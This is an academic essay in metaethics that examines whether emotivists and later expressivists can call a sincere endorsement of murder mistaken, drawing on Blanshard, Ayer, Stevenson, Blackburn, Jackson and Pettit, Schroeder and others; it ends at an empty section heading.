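Blanshard repeated the argument with a whale in his later chapter in the Gifford Archives. A passenger comes on deck in the morning, finds that the ship struck a whale during the night, and says that its suffering was a very bad thing. We would be baffled if someone replied that the whale suffered at two o'clock but that there was nothing bad about it until five hours later. In a second version, the ship's mate has made the story up. On learning this, the passenger would be relieved and would say he had been mistaken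 in thinking that something bad had happened. Blanshard claimed that the emotivist can't explain either reaction, because the passenger's feeling was just as real as if there had been a whale.

Paul Edwards, who held a modified form of emotivism, replied that Blanshard had confused two theories. According to one, my disapproval *makes* a thing bad, so that its badness begins and ends with my disapproval. Edwards knew of nobody who had ever believed this. The emotivist holds that in *calling* a thing bad I express disapproval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stevenson gives the same answer, that Blanshard treated Stevenson's theory of what it is to think that something is bad as a theory of what badness is.

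This answers the case of the unseen rabbit. An emotivist can say that its suffering would have been bad even if nobody had found it, and in saying so he expresses his opposition to unseen suffering. The invented whale isn't a problem for him either, because the passenger had a false belief about what happened in the night, and people are naturally relieved to learn that something they oppose hasn't happened.

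The same reply answers what Blanshard calls "the perfect crime". A trusted manservant alters his rich employer's will, poisons him painlessly, and is never suspected. Nobody disapproves, because only the murderer knows, and he is delighted. Blanshard concluded that for an emotivist no wrong has been done. But we disapprove of undiscovered murder when we hear the story, so an emotivist can object to it even if nobody in the story does.

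Blanshard answered that he had never accused emotivists of believing that feelings create badness. An ordinary person wants to know whether the rabbit's suffering was bad independently of how anybody feels, and he thought emotivists had to answer no. But an emotivist can answer yes if the question is whether to be against such suffering even where nobody minds it. If the question is whether the suffering had a further property, badness, which our statements describe, the early emotivists did answer no. They couldn't express this by saying "The suffering wasn't bad", though, because on their theory that sentence would express tolerance of it. Price makes a similar point about later versions of the theory, that if moral language doesn't describe anything, we can't use it to deny that there are moral facts.

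Blanshard's objection about fitting attitudes is harder to dismiss. He describes a painting of a Roman arena in which a defeated gladiator appeals for mercy while elegant ladies, looking faintly amused, turn their thumbs down. He thinks the picture disturbs us because amusement isn't a fitting response to a bloody and painful death. He argues that if death and pain have no value in themselves, nothing about them could make horror more fitting than amusement, so the two attitudes are "equally arbitrary".

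### The argument step by step

The charge against emotivism combines Russell's worry with Blanshard's point about fitting attitudes:

1. A person makes a mistake only if something she thinks, says or feels can fail to be true, or fail to fit its object, and does fail.
2. The moral part of "Murder is good" states nothing, so it can't fail to be true.
3. Murder has no value of its own for an attitude to match, so approval of murder can't fail to fit it.
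4. The sincere endorser's non-moral beliefs are true, and her attitudes are consistent.
5. So the sincere endorser makes no mistake.

The critic adds that she obviously does make one, and blames emotivism for the claims that lead to the opposite conclusion.

Not every mistake is a failure of truth or fit, because people also make mistakes in what they do. Anscombe's shopper makes one if he picks up margarine when his list says butter, even if he has no false belief about what is on the list. He fails to do what he meant to do, whereas the endorser means to approve of murder and does. People also call a choice a mistake if they come to regret it. Damböck reports that Carnap wanted value statements to express what would satisfy a person "in the long run", and not just a passing mood. By that standard, a man who praised murder in a fit of rage could be making a mistake. The endorser's approval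 is settled, so she isn't making that kind of mistake.

Ayer would accept that the moral part of her remark can't be false. Stevenson's second pattern of analysis makes little difference. It gives her remark a descriptive part that could be false, but if her standards pick out boldness and profit, and she knows which murders are bold and profitable, she can describe them correctly. Later expressivists who are minimalists about truth would object to the second step, because they can use "It is false that murder is good" to mean that murder isn't good.

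Some attitudes fail to fit their objects in a way any emotivist would recognise. Fear of a grass snake doesn't fit, because the snake is harmless, and gratitude to someone for a present doesn't fit if somebody else sent it. Both attitudes rest on a false belief, but the person who sincerely endorses cruelty has no false belief. Blanshard therefore needs a kind of fit that can be missing even when a person has all the facts right.

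An emotivist can talk about this kind of fit too. "Amusement is not a fitting response to a man's death" sounds like a moral judgement, and he can use it to express disapproval of the amused ladies. So he doesn't have to agree that amusement and horror are equally arbitrary. Blanshard claims that if the gladiator's death had no value in itself, there would be nothing "left to favour or condemn". This seems wrong, because the man's pain and terror would be left, and they are what most of us condemn. Similarly, someone can hate the noise of a drill for being loud and harsh without detecting a further quality of hatefulness in it. But the endorser can also point to features of murder that she likes. As Blanshard thought, emotivism provides no further fact that makes our reasons for condemning murder better than her reasons for praising it.

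Perhaps nobody could approve of murder consistently. Blanshard imagines asking a man who defends torturing prisoners whether this is inconsistent with not wanting such pain inflicted on himself. The man answers that likings can't be inconsistent with anything. Emotivists needn't accept this answer, since Ayer thought we could show that an opponent was misapplying his own principles. An emotivist could therefore ask someone who endorses murder how she feels about her own murder, which she must also approve of to be consistent. She might still want to live, just as a man can support conscription and dread being called up. Allan would call this a conflict between her values and her ordinary wants. Such a person would be extremely strange and may never have existed, but the argument only requires that she be possible.

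If we accept what the early emotivists said about moral language, it seems to follow that a sincere endorsement of cruelty cannot be mistaken. The dispute is then about whether this conclusion is so incredible that we should reject the theory. Pigden, in *Two Arguments for Emotivism and a Methodological Moral*, defends a rule that favours the critics. He thinks that if a new theory of meaning implies something surprising about ordinary words, our ordinary understanding of those words is usually better evidence than the theory. He uses this rule against the theories of meaning that Ayer used, and Russell could have used, to reach emotivism, and it is persuasive there.

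The objection is less decisive against the claim that someone who endorses murder makes no mistake. We are completely certain that approving of murder is horrible, and "She is mistaken" is a natural way to say so. But the critic needs us to be just as certain of the narrower claim that she is wrong in the way a person can be wrong about a date. Many people do believe this, and emotivists can't agree with them, which is a real weakness of the theory. But our horror at her attitude isn't by itself evidence that she has made that sort of error.

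### The ways in which an endorsement can be at fault

Early emotivists could criticize a moral statement in several ways without calling it false. We can ask whether each criticism applies to someone who sincerely endorses cruelty.

| Possible fault | Does early emotivism allow for it? | Does it apply to the sincere endorser? |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere | Yes. A speaker can lack the attitude she expresses | No. She approves of murder, as she says |
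| Misinformed | Yes. An attitude can rest on a false belief | No. She knows all the non-moral facts |
| Inconsistent | Yes. A person can misapply her own principles or have attitudes that conflict | No. She makes no exceptions, even for herself |
| Condemned by others | Yes. Others can disapprove of her attitude | Yes. Nearly everyone does |
| Condemned by the speaker | Yes. A person can disapprove of one of her own attitudes | No. She is content with her approval of murder |
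| False | Not in the moral part of a statement | No. The moral part of her remark states nothing |
| Unfitting | Only as another way of expressing disapproval | Only in the sense that others condemn it |

Most people who approve of terrible things have at least one of the faults she avoids. For example, they believe lies about their victims, make exceptions for their friends, or feel ashamed of themselves afterwards. In Allan's milder example of shame, a man who thinks he ought to mow his disabled neighbour's lawn, but is too lazy to do it, disapproves of his own reluctance and feels guilty. Similarly, a man who discovered that he was prejudiced against people of other races could be appalled and try to overcome his prejudice. Emotivists can therefore criticise most real defenders of cruelty on grounds those defenders might accept.

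Blanshard thought that people recognise another kind of moral mistake. A traveller carefully works out how much to pay a porter, considering the man's time and effort, and later sees that he should have paid more. He thinks that he was wrong before, and that his feelings changed because he saw this. An emotivist can say that he went from approving of what he paid to disapproving of it, but must still explain why the change seems like a discovery. The example doesn't help us find fault with the endorser, though, since she has no such second thoughts.

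### Why "not false" doesn't mean "acceptable"

Blanshard complains that, according to emotivism, a Sicilian bandit is no more likely than the Pope to be mistaken on a moral question. This sounds scandalous because saying that someone isn't mistaken is normally praise, but the emotivist isn't praising the bandit. Threats can't be false either, and nobody thinks this makes them acceptable.

Ayer defended himself along these lines in *On the Analysis of Moral Judgements* (1949, reprinted 1972). He explained that the theory described what people do when they make moral judgements and didn't suggest which ones to make. Nor did it imply that morality is unimportant, since that would itself be a value judgement. Blanshard, in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, quotes Ayer's concession that people can properly call moral statements true or false in ordinary English. Ayer said he was only proposing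 a stricter use of words such as "fact" and "proposition", and didn't hold that all moral statements are false.

Blanshard replied that this was a substantial theory presented as a proposal about words, because it implied that most people had been badly mistaken about what they were doing when they made moral judgements. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't affect Ayer's point about indifference. People can misunderstand moral judgement and still rightly expect a philosopher who explains it differently to go on opposing murder.

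Russell's critics accused him of inconsistency for campaigning so passionately while holding that values were subjective. He answered that his moral judgements expressed strong desires about what mankind should desire, and "I feel such desires, so why not express them?" This seems a sufficient answer. Emotivists become inconsistent only if they try to derive a moral conclusion from the theory, for example that nobody has a right to impose values on others because all values are only feelings. That conclusion is itself a moral judgement, and emotivism supports it no more than it supports its opposite. Blanshard quotes a complaint about emotivists who made this mistake.

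Emotivists can also disapprove of the endorser's attitude. I can disapprove of murder and of people's approving of it. Someone can have the first attitude without the second, as when a man disapproves of gambling but doesn't mind if his friends approve of it. With murder, nearly all of us have both attitudes, which is part of why her remark shocks us although she hasn't killed anyone.

A relativist grants that "Murder is good" is true by the endorser's standards, but Stevenson denied that his view was a form of relativism. Allan explains that some critics read a similar idea into Stevenson's account of reasons, taking him to say that a good reason is one that succeeds in changing someone's attitude. On that reading, an effective lie would be a good reason. But Stevenson distinguished whether a reason works from whether it is good, and held that calling a reason good is a moral evaluation.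 He also denied that his view had the "chaotic" implication that any method of argument is as good as another so long as it impresses people. If he said that the endorser's reasons were as good as ours, he would be taking her side to some extent, and his theory gave him no reason to do that.

### The endorser's disapproval of our disapproval

The endorser can use all these replies herself, so the emotivist's account of moral language favours neither side. She can disapprove of our disapproval of murder and call it cowardly or sentimental. If we say that her approval doesn't fit what murder is, she can say the same about our horror. If we say that "not false" doesn't mean "acceptable", she will agree, and add that our opposition to murder isn't acceptable to her.

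Emotivism's best argument is its explanation of moral motivation, but that explanation fits a sincere endorsement of cruelty exactly as well as it fits our condemnation of it. Blanshard says that a member of the Ku Klux Klan favours his own morality as warmly as a saint favours hers.

Carnap and Hans Freyer, a German sociologist who was his friend in the early 1920s, held much the same theory of moral judgement but opposed each other politically. Both believed that moral judgements rest on feeling alone, and that people who agree on the facts may still differ about values. Damböck describes how Freyer combined these ideas with fascism and called for a leader who would follow his instincts. Carnap wanted people to examine the consequences of their values, and how those values fit together, before adopting them. But he accepted that his recommendation to be as rational as possible was itself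 a value, so he couldn't prove to Freyer that it was correct.

Blanshard thought this left emotivists unable to choose between the two sides. Stevenson had defended persuasion by remarking that we shouldn't get rid of doctors in order to get rid of quacks. Blanshard asked how an emotivist could tell the doctors from the quacks, except by seeing which of them agreed with him. The emotivist can answer that he judges them by what they do, not by whether they share his attitudes. He opposes the Klan, for example, because it terrorises people. But he has to admit that he is already taking a side when he distinguishes doctors from quacks, and that he can't offer a ruling between himself and the Klansman that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

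An emotivist may reply that showing the endorser to be mistaken would achieve less than his critics hope. Even if realists are right and we can prove to her that murder is wrong, externalists hold that she could accept the proof and carry on as before, as indifferent as Patrick. Rationalists would say that she is irrational if she accepts the proof and isn't moved, but she might not mind being irrational. She might also reject the proof. We would still have to lock our doors and call the police, just as we would if emotivism were true.

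This is a good answer to anyone who wants moral truth in order to control people like her. It doesn't show that moral truth doesn't exist, or that we would lose nothing without it. Proof that smoking causes cancer may not stop a man from smoking, but he is still mistaken if he rejects it. Blanshard mainly wanted to be able to say that our own view of murder was correct, and whether the endorser could be persuaded of it is a separate question.

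The lack of a ruling seems to matter more to people who haven't made up their minds. Allan gives the example of a young father deciding whether to put his elderly mother in a nursing home or look after her himself, which would disrupt the rest of the family. He asks a friend what he ought to do. In Allan's view, the father is trying to settle a conflict between his own attitudes, and the friend can help by pointing out facts he has overlooked. The father would probably say that he was looking for the right answer, not just asking which attitude to have. If there is a right answer, emotivism leaves it out, but if there isn't, the friend has given him as much help as anyone could.

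### Whether accepting emotivism would do harm

Blanshard's prediction of an international disaster was partly about disputes between countries. Suppose one country accuses another of unprovoked aggression and takes it to an international court. The court needs principles that hold whatever the judges feel. If emotivism is true, he argued, the judges can only express their feelings about the invasion, and neither country has any reason to respect them. Russell had drawn a similar conclusion from his own theory, writing that people whose ultimate values differ can settle the matter only by emotional appeals or by force, and in the last resort by war.

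This exaggerates what would follow. Countries can agree on rules because they all want to avoid war, and a court can apply the rules impartially without first establishing that they are objectively true. Blanshard accepted that such an arrangement would be better than nothing, but thought it would be unstable, because a country strong enough to break the rules would see no reason not to. A powerful country that believed in objective morality might also break them if it thought morality was on its side.

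During the First World War, Russell was disgusted by the righteousness of every country involved, and he came to think that people would be less cruel and less eager to punish one another if they recognised that values were subjective. Pigden relates that Russell's visit to Russia after the revolution disappointed this hope, because the Bolsheviks held something like his view of values and were as cruel as anyone.

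These examples support neither prediction very well. The righteous nations of 1914 believed in moral truth and the Bolsheviks didn't, yet both took part in slaughter, and both had many other reasons for what they did. Emotivism doesn't imply that people should stop caring about morality, but some might take it as an excuse to do so, and that misunderstanding could do harm. Nobody has shown that this would happen on the scale Blanshard feared.

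Emotivism could be true even if believing it did harm. Russell didn't give up his view of values when it failed to make people kinder, and he had long argued that a belief isn't true just because it is useful. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis, a fierce opponent of subjectivism about values, agreed. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he predicted that teaching subjectivism would destroy society, but added that this was "not necessarily a refutation", since people might die from accepting a true doctrine. If emotivism were dangerous, we might have a moral reason not to teach it to children, and emotivists could agree.

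In his later book, Blanshard said that we can't prove an analysis wrong by showing that it would be inconvenient to accept. He therefore restated the objection as one about meaning. People generally believe that moral disputes have correct answers, and an analysis of what they mean has to fit this belief. This is a better argument, and Khoo and Knobe's results for two speakers from the same culture give it some support.

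Allan replies that people can be wrong about what they are doing. An atheist sociologist might explain churchgoing by human needs and social pressure, and the churchgoers' belief that they are worshipping God would not count against that explanation. But the comparison supports emotivism less than Allan needs. The sociologist can explain why people say "God exists" without denying that they are making a claim, which as an atheist he thinks is false. If people who call murder wrong likewise mean to state an objective truth, and there is no such truth, then Mackie's error theory describes them better than emotivism does.

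## Whether talk of moral truth lets the emotivist call the endorsement false

An emotivist can also accept the common belief that moral disputes have correct answers. Russell, Carnap and the young Ayer assumed that if "Murder is good" expresses an attitude, it can't be true or false. Many of their successors think this assumption relies on an inflated idea of truth.

On the inflated view, truth is a real relation between a sentence and the world. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because it corresponds to a fact, and a sentence that only expresses approval seems to have nothing to correspond to. Minimalists about truth deny that there is any such relation to explain. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frank Ramsey (1927), to call a sentence true is just to affirm it. "It is true that Canberra is the capital" adds nothing to "Canberra is the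 capital". The word "true" is still useful because it lets us agree with people without repeating them, as when a juror decides that everything the witness said was true.

### Calling the endorsement false

If minimalism is right, an emotivist can reach the verdict that Ayer's theory seemed to rule out:

1. Someone who says "It is true that murder is good" affirms that murder is good, and nothing more.
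2. Someone who says "It is false that murder is good" affirms that murder is not good, and nothing more.
3. Anyone who condemns murder will affirm that murder is not good.
4. So anyone who condemns murder may say that it is false that murder is good.
5. The sincere endorser said that murder is good. So anyone who condemns murder may say that what she said is false.

To call the endorser mistaken, we also need to show that she has a false *belief*, and here the emotivist can appeal to minimalism about belief. *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too* (Köhler 2021) describes a minimalist conception on which a belief is any state of mind that people express by asserting a meaningful declarative sentence. "Murder is good" is such a sentence, so the approval it expresses counts as the belief that murder is good. We have just called that false, so the endorser has a false belief, just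 like someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The derivation requires moral sentences to fit grammatically after "It is true that". "It is true that hurrah for murder" is ungrammatical, so the emotivist can't treat moral sentences as simple cheers. The derivation also requires a working account of "not", which emotivists have found surprisingly hard to provide. They can't explain "Murder is not good" as "It is false that murder is good", because they have already explained "false" using "not".

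The endorser can use the same steps against us. She thinks that murder is good, so she may say that it is false that murder is bad, and that we are mistaken. Minimalism therefore doesn't favour either side. But two people who disagree about the capital of Australia can also each call the other's statement false, and this doesn't show that neither is right.

Ayer thought that "is true" adds nothing to a proposition, but he denied that moral sentences express propositions, so he could claim that they are neither true nor false. A minimalist about propositions as well as truth can't make this claim. If "Murder is good" is not true, then murder is not good, and if it is not false, then it is not the case that murder is not good. For the minimalist, calling the sentence neither true nor false is therefore a contradiction.

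With quasi-realism, Blackburn aims to recover the features of moral language that tempt people toward realism, while starting only from attitudes. In a passage Köhler quotes, he argues that once we may say it is true that some social arrangements are unjust, we run "no further theoretical risks" by adding that injustice is a feature of them. The same argument should apply to "It is a fact that murder is wrong". Minimalism also lets an emotivist agree that when two people contradict each other about a moral question, at least one of them is incorrect, which removes one obstacle that Khoo and Knobe's experiments created for Ayer.

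### Murder in a world that approves of it

People who speak of moral truth usually think that it doesn't depend on what people feel. Most of us would say that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. This sounds like a claim about where moral facts come from, and so like something an emotivist can't accept.

Blackburn takes the claim that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved of it to be a moral judgement. Suppose that an advertising campaign made everybody, including us, approve of murder. To decide whether murder would still be wrong, we imagine the killings in that world and react to them with the attitudes we have now, not the ones we would have after the campaign. The imagined victims are as frightened as victims in our world and lose as much, so we oppose their murders too. When we say that murder would still be wrong, we express this opposition and reject any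 moral standard on which approval could make murder acceptable.

Someone who denied the statement would be accepting such a standard, and would have to think that a government could deal with murder equally well by preventing it or by teaching people to like it. This is why Blackburn and Gibbard suggest that denying that moral facts are independent of our thoughts and feelings means taking a moral position, one that most people find repellent.

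Other cases support this reading, because we sometimes judge that an act's wrongness does depend on an attitude. It may be wrong to call a man by a nickname he hates, but it would stop being wrong if he came to like it. To decide that feelings matter to nicknames but don't excuse murder, we think about nicknames and murder, and a theory of moral language doesn't seem to help. The treatment also generalises Edwards's reply to Blanshard about the unseen rabbit.

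A realist may answer that she was asking whether murder's wrongness is part of the world in the way that a victim's death is, whatever moral standards anyone applies. Blackburn would doubt that this question means anything beyond the moral one. If he is wrong about that, his account of the sentence may fit how people ordinarily use it and still leave her question unanswered.

### Whether both sides can be right

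The endorser can sincerely say that murder is good because she approves of it, and we can sincerely deny this because we disapprove. A critic may conclude that each claim is true for the person who makes it, which would make the emotivist a relativist.

For a minimalist about truth, "Both sides are right" is a contradiction if taken literally. Calling the endorser's claim true affirms that murder is good, and calling ours true affirms that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Blackburn and Timmons that looks for a more sensible reading. Perhaps the speaker means that each person should do whatever she believes is right. This is coherent, but it is a moral view, and a very deferential one, since it implies that the endorser should kill people. Anyone with firm moral opinions will reject it. An emotivist who opposes murder should therefore say that we are right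 and the endorser is wrong, whereas Ayer thought it made no sense to ask which side was right.

The relativist may protest that by "true" she meant true by a certain standard. An emotivist can grant that murder is good *by the endorser's standards*, which describes those standards without agreeing with them. The relativist may still complain that nothing favours our standards except that they are ours. The emotivist will answer that what murder does to its victims is a reason to favour our standards. He treats this complaint, too, as a moral question about which reasons are good ones. The endorser can answer that question differently, but that doesn't make her answer as good as ours.

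### Jackson and Pettit's argument from Locke

The reply to relativism assumes that a moral sentence can express an attitude without being about that attitude. Jackson and Pettit (1998) argue in *A problem for expressivism* that this is impossible, and that expressivism turns into subjectivism once we ask how people could have learned to use moral words.

Jackson and Pettit begin with John Locke's observation that words are voluntary signs. People have to agree, at least implicitly, on what to use a word for, and they can't do this unless they know what that thing is. You couldn't agree to use the word "Fred" for a certain shape, for example, if you weren't allowed to see the shape. So if English speakers use "good" to express approval, they must be able to recognise approval in themselves, and they will call a thing good only when they believe that they approve of it. That belief is true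 if they do approve and false if they don't, so "That is good" is true when the speaker approves of the thing. On this account, someone who approves of murder and calls it good has said something true about herself.

Expressivists point out that "Boo!" is a conventional sign of a feeling and isn't true or false. Jackson and Pettit agree, but think this is because the word is so loosely connected with our feelings. They compare it to "but". In "She is poor but honest", the word suggests a contrast, yet the convention isn't firm enough to make the sentence false if there is none. Expressivists can't say that moral words are connected with attitudes this loosely, because the connection is supposed to explain what moral words mean. Jackson and Pettit deal with commands by arguing that "Shut the door" is true whenever the speaker is commanding somebody to shut the door. Few people would call a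 command true, but Jackson and Pettit reply that their topic isn't what counts as good English.

Schroeder (2010), in *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, answers that the argument would prove far too much. I can sincerely say "Grass is green" only if I believe that grass is green. If the conditions for using a sentence were always the conditions for its truth, "Grass is green" would be true whenever I believed it, which is obviously not the case. Being entitled to say something doesn't make it true. Expressivists claim that "Stealing is wrong" is related to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. They can therefore say that disapproval entitles a speaker to say "Stealing is wrong" without making the sentence true.

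The comparison with grass also shows the problem with subjectivism. If "Stealing is wrong" meant "I disapprove of stealing", then "If I didn't disapprove of stealing, it wouldn't be wrong" would be trivially correct, because it would mean "If I didn't disapprove of stealing, I wouldn't disapprove of it." A theory on which "Grass is green" meant "I believe that grass is green" would make "If I didn't believe that grass is green, it wouldn't be green" trivially correct, which is equally absurd. Expressivists say that both theories confuse what a sentence expresses with what it reports.

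Jackson and Pettit anticipated the comparison. They say that "Snow is white" avoids being a report of the speaker's belief only because it reports something else, the colour of snow. Approval gives moral sentences nothing suitable to report. If I approve of people keeping their promises, I favour their keeping them, but "Keeping promises is right" doesn't report that they do. The minimalist will answer that the sentence reports that keeping promises is right. This is uninformative, but so is saying that "Snow is white" reports that snow is white.

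Jackson and Pettit are right that this answer doesn't explain what rightness is, but their argument from Locke seems to fail. A child learns to say "white" by looking at snow, without checking whether she believes that it is white. Similarly, she could learn to say "wrong" by seeing one child hit another and minding it. She needs to have the attitude, but not a belief about her own attitudes.

Schroeder discusses Jussi Suikkanen's later version of the charge, on which expressivists must accept that everything is wrong if and only if they disapprove of it. It would be odd for me to say that an act is wrong but that I don't think so, just as it would be odd to say that George W. Bush is in Texas but that I don't believe he is. But I don't conclude that Texas contains all and only the things I believe to be there, since I know my beliefs are incomplete and some are probably false. An expressivist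 can be equally modest about her disapproval, although Andy Egan has argued that she can't extend this modesty to her deepest attitudes.

Woods objects to the exact comparison that Schroeder relies on, arguing that a speaker can coherently say "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." This is a problem for expressivists, but it doesn't help Jackson and Pettit, because the sentence would be a contradiction if "Murder is wrong" reported the speaker's disapproval.

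### Whether the quasi-realist recovers only the words

In the minimalist's sense, calling the endorser's claim false just means that murder is not good. An emotivist explains that sentence by our opposition to murder, and Ayer already opposed murder. A critic may therefore feel that the quasi-realist has added the word "false" to Ayer's theory without otherwise changing its account of the endorser.

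Harcourt's *Quasi-Realism and Ethical Appearances* (2005) poses a related dilemma for quasi-realists, who want to show that the familiar features of moral language are consistent with expressivism. If those features make moral statements appear to represent how things are, expressivism implies that the appearance is false, and it is hard to see how quasi-realists have saved it. If they don't, moral language never looked any different from what expressivists say it is, so quasi-realists had no appearance to save.

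Quasi-realists can reply that "false" doesn't add anything in claims about capitals either. "It is false that Sydney is the capital" amounts to "Sydney is not the capital." If the critic finds the word satisfying there but empty in the moral case, the word can't be what makes the difference. This is a good reply as far as truth is concerned, and I think it is natural to look for the difference elsewhere. The fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain why people who check come to believe that it is. An expressivist doesn't think that murder's wrongness explains our opposition to murder in that way.

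### What explains moral talk

James Dreier called the underlying difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism. An emotivist who begins with a minimal account of truth can also give minimal accounts of belief, fact and property. He can then say that moral judgements are beliefs, that some of them are true and state facts, and that wrongness is a property of murder. Non-cognitivists originally denied these claims, and if they now accept everything that realists accept, they seem to have become realists.

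They could reserve their denials for "robust" truth and "robust" belief, but would then have to explain what "robust" adds. Dreier proposes comparing what each side uses to explain moral thought. As Golub summarises the proposal in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists appeal to moral facts and properties when they explain what it is to have a moral belief, while expressivists appeal to attitudes that resemble desires. Both can say that the endorser believes murder to be good. A realist explains this by relating her to goodness, the property she takes murder to have, while an expressivist explains it by her being in favour of murder and doesn't need to mention goodness.

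Mackie's error theory is an awkward case for this proposal. He thought there were no moral properties, so he couldn't use them to explain moral belief, but he wasn't an expressivist. Dreier might distinguish him by Mackie's claim that moral beliefs *represent* the world as containing such properties, an idea the expressivist's explanation doesn't use. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier no longer looks for a single correct way to draw the line, and allows that different ways are best for different purposes.

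The proposal identifies what the critic found missing from the minimalist's verdict. The endorser's belief is false, but its falsity plays no part in the expressivist's account of what she thinks or how she came to think it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that minimal facts and properties probably can't explain what realists want robust ones to explain. This is a loss only if something about moral thought needs that sort of explanation.

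### Lewis's charge of make-believe

The philosopher David Lewis offered another way to tell the two sides apart in a chapter of Kalderon's *Fictionalism in Metaphysics* (2005). He supposed that Blackburn's programme had succeeded and that the quasi-realist could repeat everything the realist said. Lewis then looked for something the quasi-realist says that the realist won't repeat, and found it in what Blackburn says before he starts talking like a realist.

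A disowning preface is an opening remark that keeps a speaker from asserting what follows. If I begin "Let's make believe the Holmes stories are true, though they aren't", I can go on to insist that Holmes really and truly lived in Baker Street without asserting it. Blackburn introduces quasi-realism by defending projectivism, the view that our moral attitudes come from our own psychology and upbringing, and that it is an error to think we have them because we detect moral properties. Lewis thought this defence worked as a disowning preface. If he was right, a quasi-realist who calls the endorsement of murder false is only making believe that moral realism is true.

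Jenkins (2006) objected in *Lewis and Blackburn on quasi-realism and fictionalism* that the argument seems to assume that a person who says "Murder is wrong" must either believe in a mind-independent moral fact or pretend to. Expressivists think that she is instead expressing her opposition to murder, and that her opposition may be entirely serious.

Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* (2025), argues that this misses Lewis's point. Lewis was asking about the realist's theoretical claims, not ordinary ones like "Eating people is wrong." Quasi-realists want to say that eating people has the property of being wrong, that this doesn't depend on our attitudes, that we can recognise it, and that anyone who does will be against eating people. These claims seem to imply that there are detectable properties that inevitably produce attitudes in us, which projectivists deny. A quasi-realist who repeats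 the realist's theory as well as the realist's moral opinions must therefore contradict himself, give up projectivism, or say some of these things without believing them.

Blackburn answered that he wanted to preserve ordinary moral practice, not mistaken theories about it. A commenter on Schwarz's essay adds that Blackburn's logic might block the step from the ordinary claims to the theoretical one. Schwarz replies that the step looks valid, and that quasi-realists have worked hard to show that moral arguments that look valid are valid.

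The quasi-realist may do better to accept the theoretical claim on a minimal reading of "property" and "detect", and to restate projectivism as a claim about explanation. They would then say that we do recognise murder's wrongness, but that recognising it consists in responding to murder with the right attitudes, and that psychology and upbringing explain why we have those attitudes. This returns us to Dreier's proposal. Even if Schwarz is right that some philosophical statements require pretence, "What the endorser said is false" does not, because it expresses opposition we really have.

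### Quasi-realism as a moral view

Köhler thinks people have used the name "quasi-realism" for two projects. The first is to show that, if expressivism is true, it makes sense to say that there are moral truths independent of our feelings or that we know some of them. He calls this conciliatory expressivism and counts it as a theory about moral thought and language. The second is to show that such claims are *correct*. He reserves the name "quasi-realism" for this project and argues that it belongs to ethics itself.

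His reason follows from Blackburn's treatment of these claims. If "It is true that eating meat is wrong" is itself a moral judgement, we have to defend it as we would any other, by arguing about animals and what we do to them. To show that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, we would argue that the best moral theories don't make an act's moral status depend on what anybody thinks of it. An expressivist theory of language can't settle these questions, since it is supposed to be neutral between moral opinions.

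Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, reaches a similar position from the realist side. He treats the objectivity of morality as a moral doctrine, and thinks it is compatible with expressivism as long as expressivism is an account of what people do when they make moral statements. On this view, a person could be both a wholehearted moral realist and an expressivist.

If Köhler is right, critics of emotivism were wrong to expect it to prove that someone who endorses murder is mistaken. An account of moral language should let us say that she is mistaken, but proving it takes moral argument. We already have that argument, which is about what murder does to people. She rejects it, but people reject good arguments about other subjects too.

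Many realists will find this evasive, because they wanted to know what makes our moral argument better than hers and the quasi-realist answers with more moral claims. Köhler accepts that quasi-realists offer nothing like the metaphysical explanations that some realists give. They can use one moral claim to explain another, as when the wrongness of inflicting pain explains why it is wrong to torture animals. If a satisfactory explanation has to come from outside morality, quasi-realists don't have one, and realists who think that moral facts are unlike any others may not either.

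### Motivation, and whether the theory is still emotivism

The repaired theory can explain moral motivation as emotivism did, because believing that murder is wrong still consists in being against it. Calling this attitude a belief, in the minimal sense, doesn't make it less able to move people. The difficulty about Patrick also remains, because a minimal account of belief won't show that a man with no attitude in favour of helping believes he ought to help.

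The argument *from* motivation, however, relied on the Humean premise that beliefs by themselves don't motivate anyone. If every state that a declarative sentence expresses is a belief, then moral judgements are beliefs, and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The expressivist therefore has to restrict the premise to ordinary, representational beliefs, and conclude only that moral judgements aren't beliefs of that kind. This requires the contrast that creeping minimalism threatened to remove. Dreier's proposal may supply it, since an expressivist can say that we explain ordinary beliefs by what they represent and moral beliefs by what they incline us to do.

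The repaired theory keeps emotivism's claim that moral statements express attitudes, and it can keep Stevenson's idea that they invite others to share those attitudes. It gives up Ayer's denial that moral statements are true or false, except in a sense of "true" that its defenders may not think worth having. It keeps emotivism's denial that moral judgements are beliefs only as a claim about how to explain those judgements. Stevenson's theory could accommodate these changes more easily than Ayer's, since Ayer presented the absence of moral truth as one of his main results. "Expressivism" is therefore a better name for the repaired theory. A person who holds it can sincerely say that the endorser of murder is mistaken, provided that she uses "mistaken" only to oppose what the endorser said.

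## Whether expressivists can think their own deepest attitudes mistaken

Someone who calls the sincere endorser mistaken may wonder whether she is mistaken herself. She can't coherently say "Murder is wrong, and I am mistaken about that", just as nobody can coherently say "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and I am mistaken about that". People do say, however, "I believe that this is wrong, but I might be mistaken." Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, borrows an everyday case from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a passenger watching the road for a driver says that she doesn't think any cars are coming, but she might be mistaken.

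Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that if I think eating meat is wrong, minimalism about truth lets me add that this is true, or that it is a fact. But it doesn't explain what I am thinking when I suspect that I might be mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains why this suspicion is hard for an expressivist to account for. Expressivists think moral judgements are more like wants than ordinary beliefs, and a want isn't mistaken just because the world fails to satisfy it.

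### Doubting oneself by one's own standards

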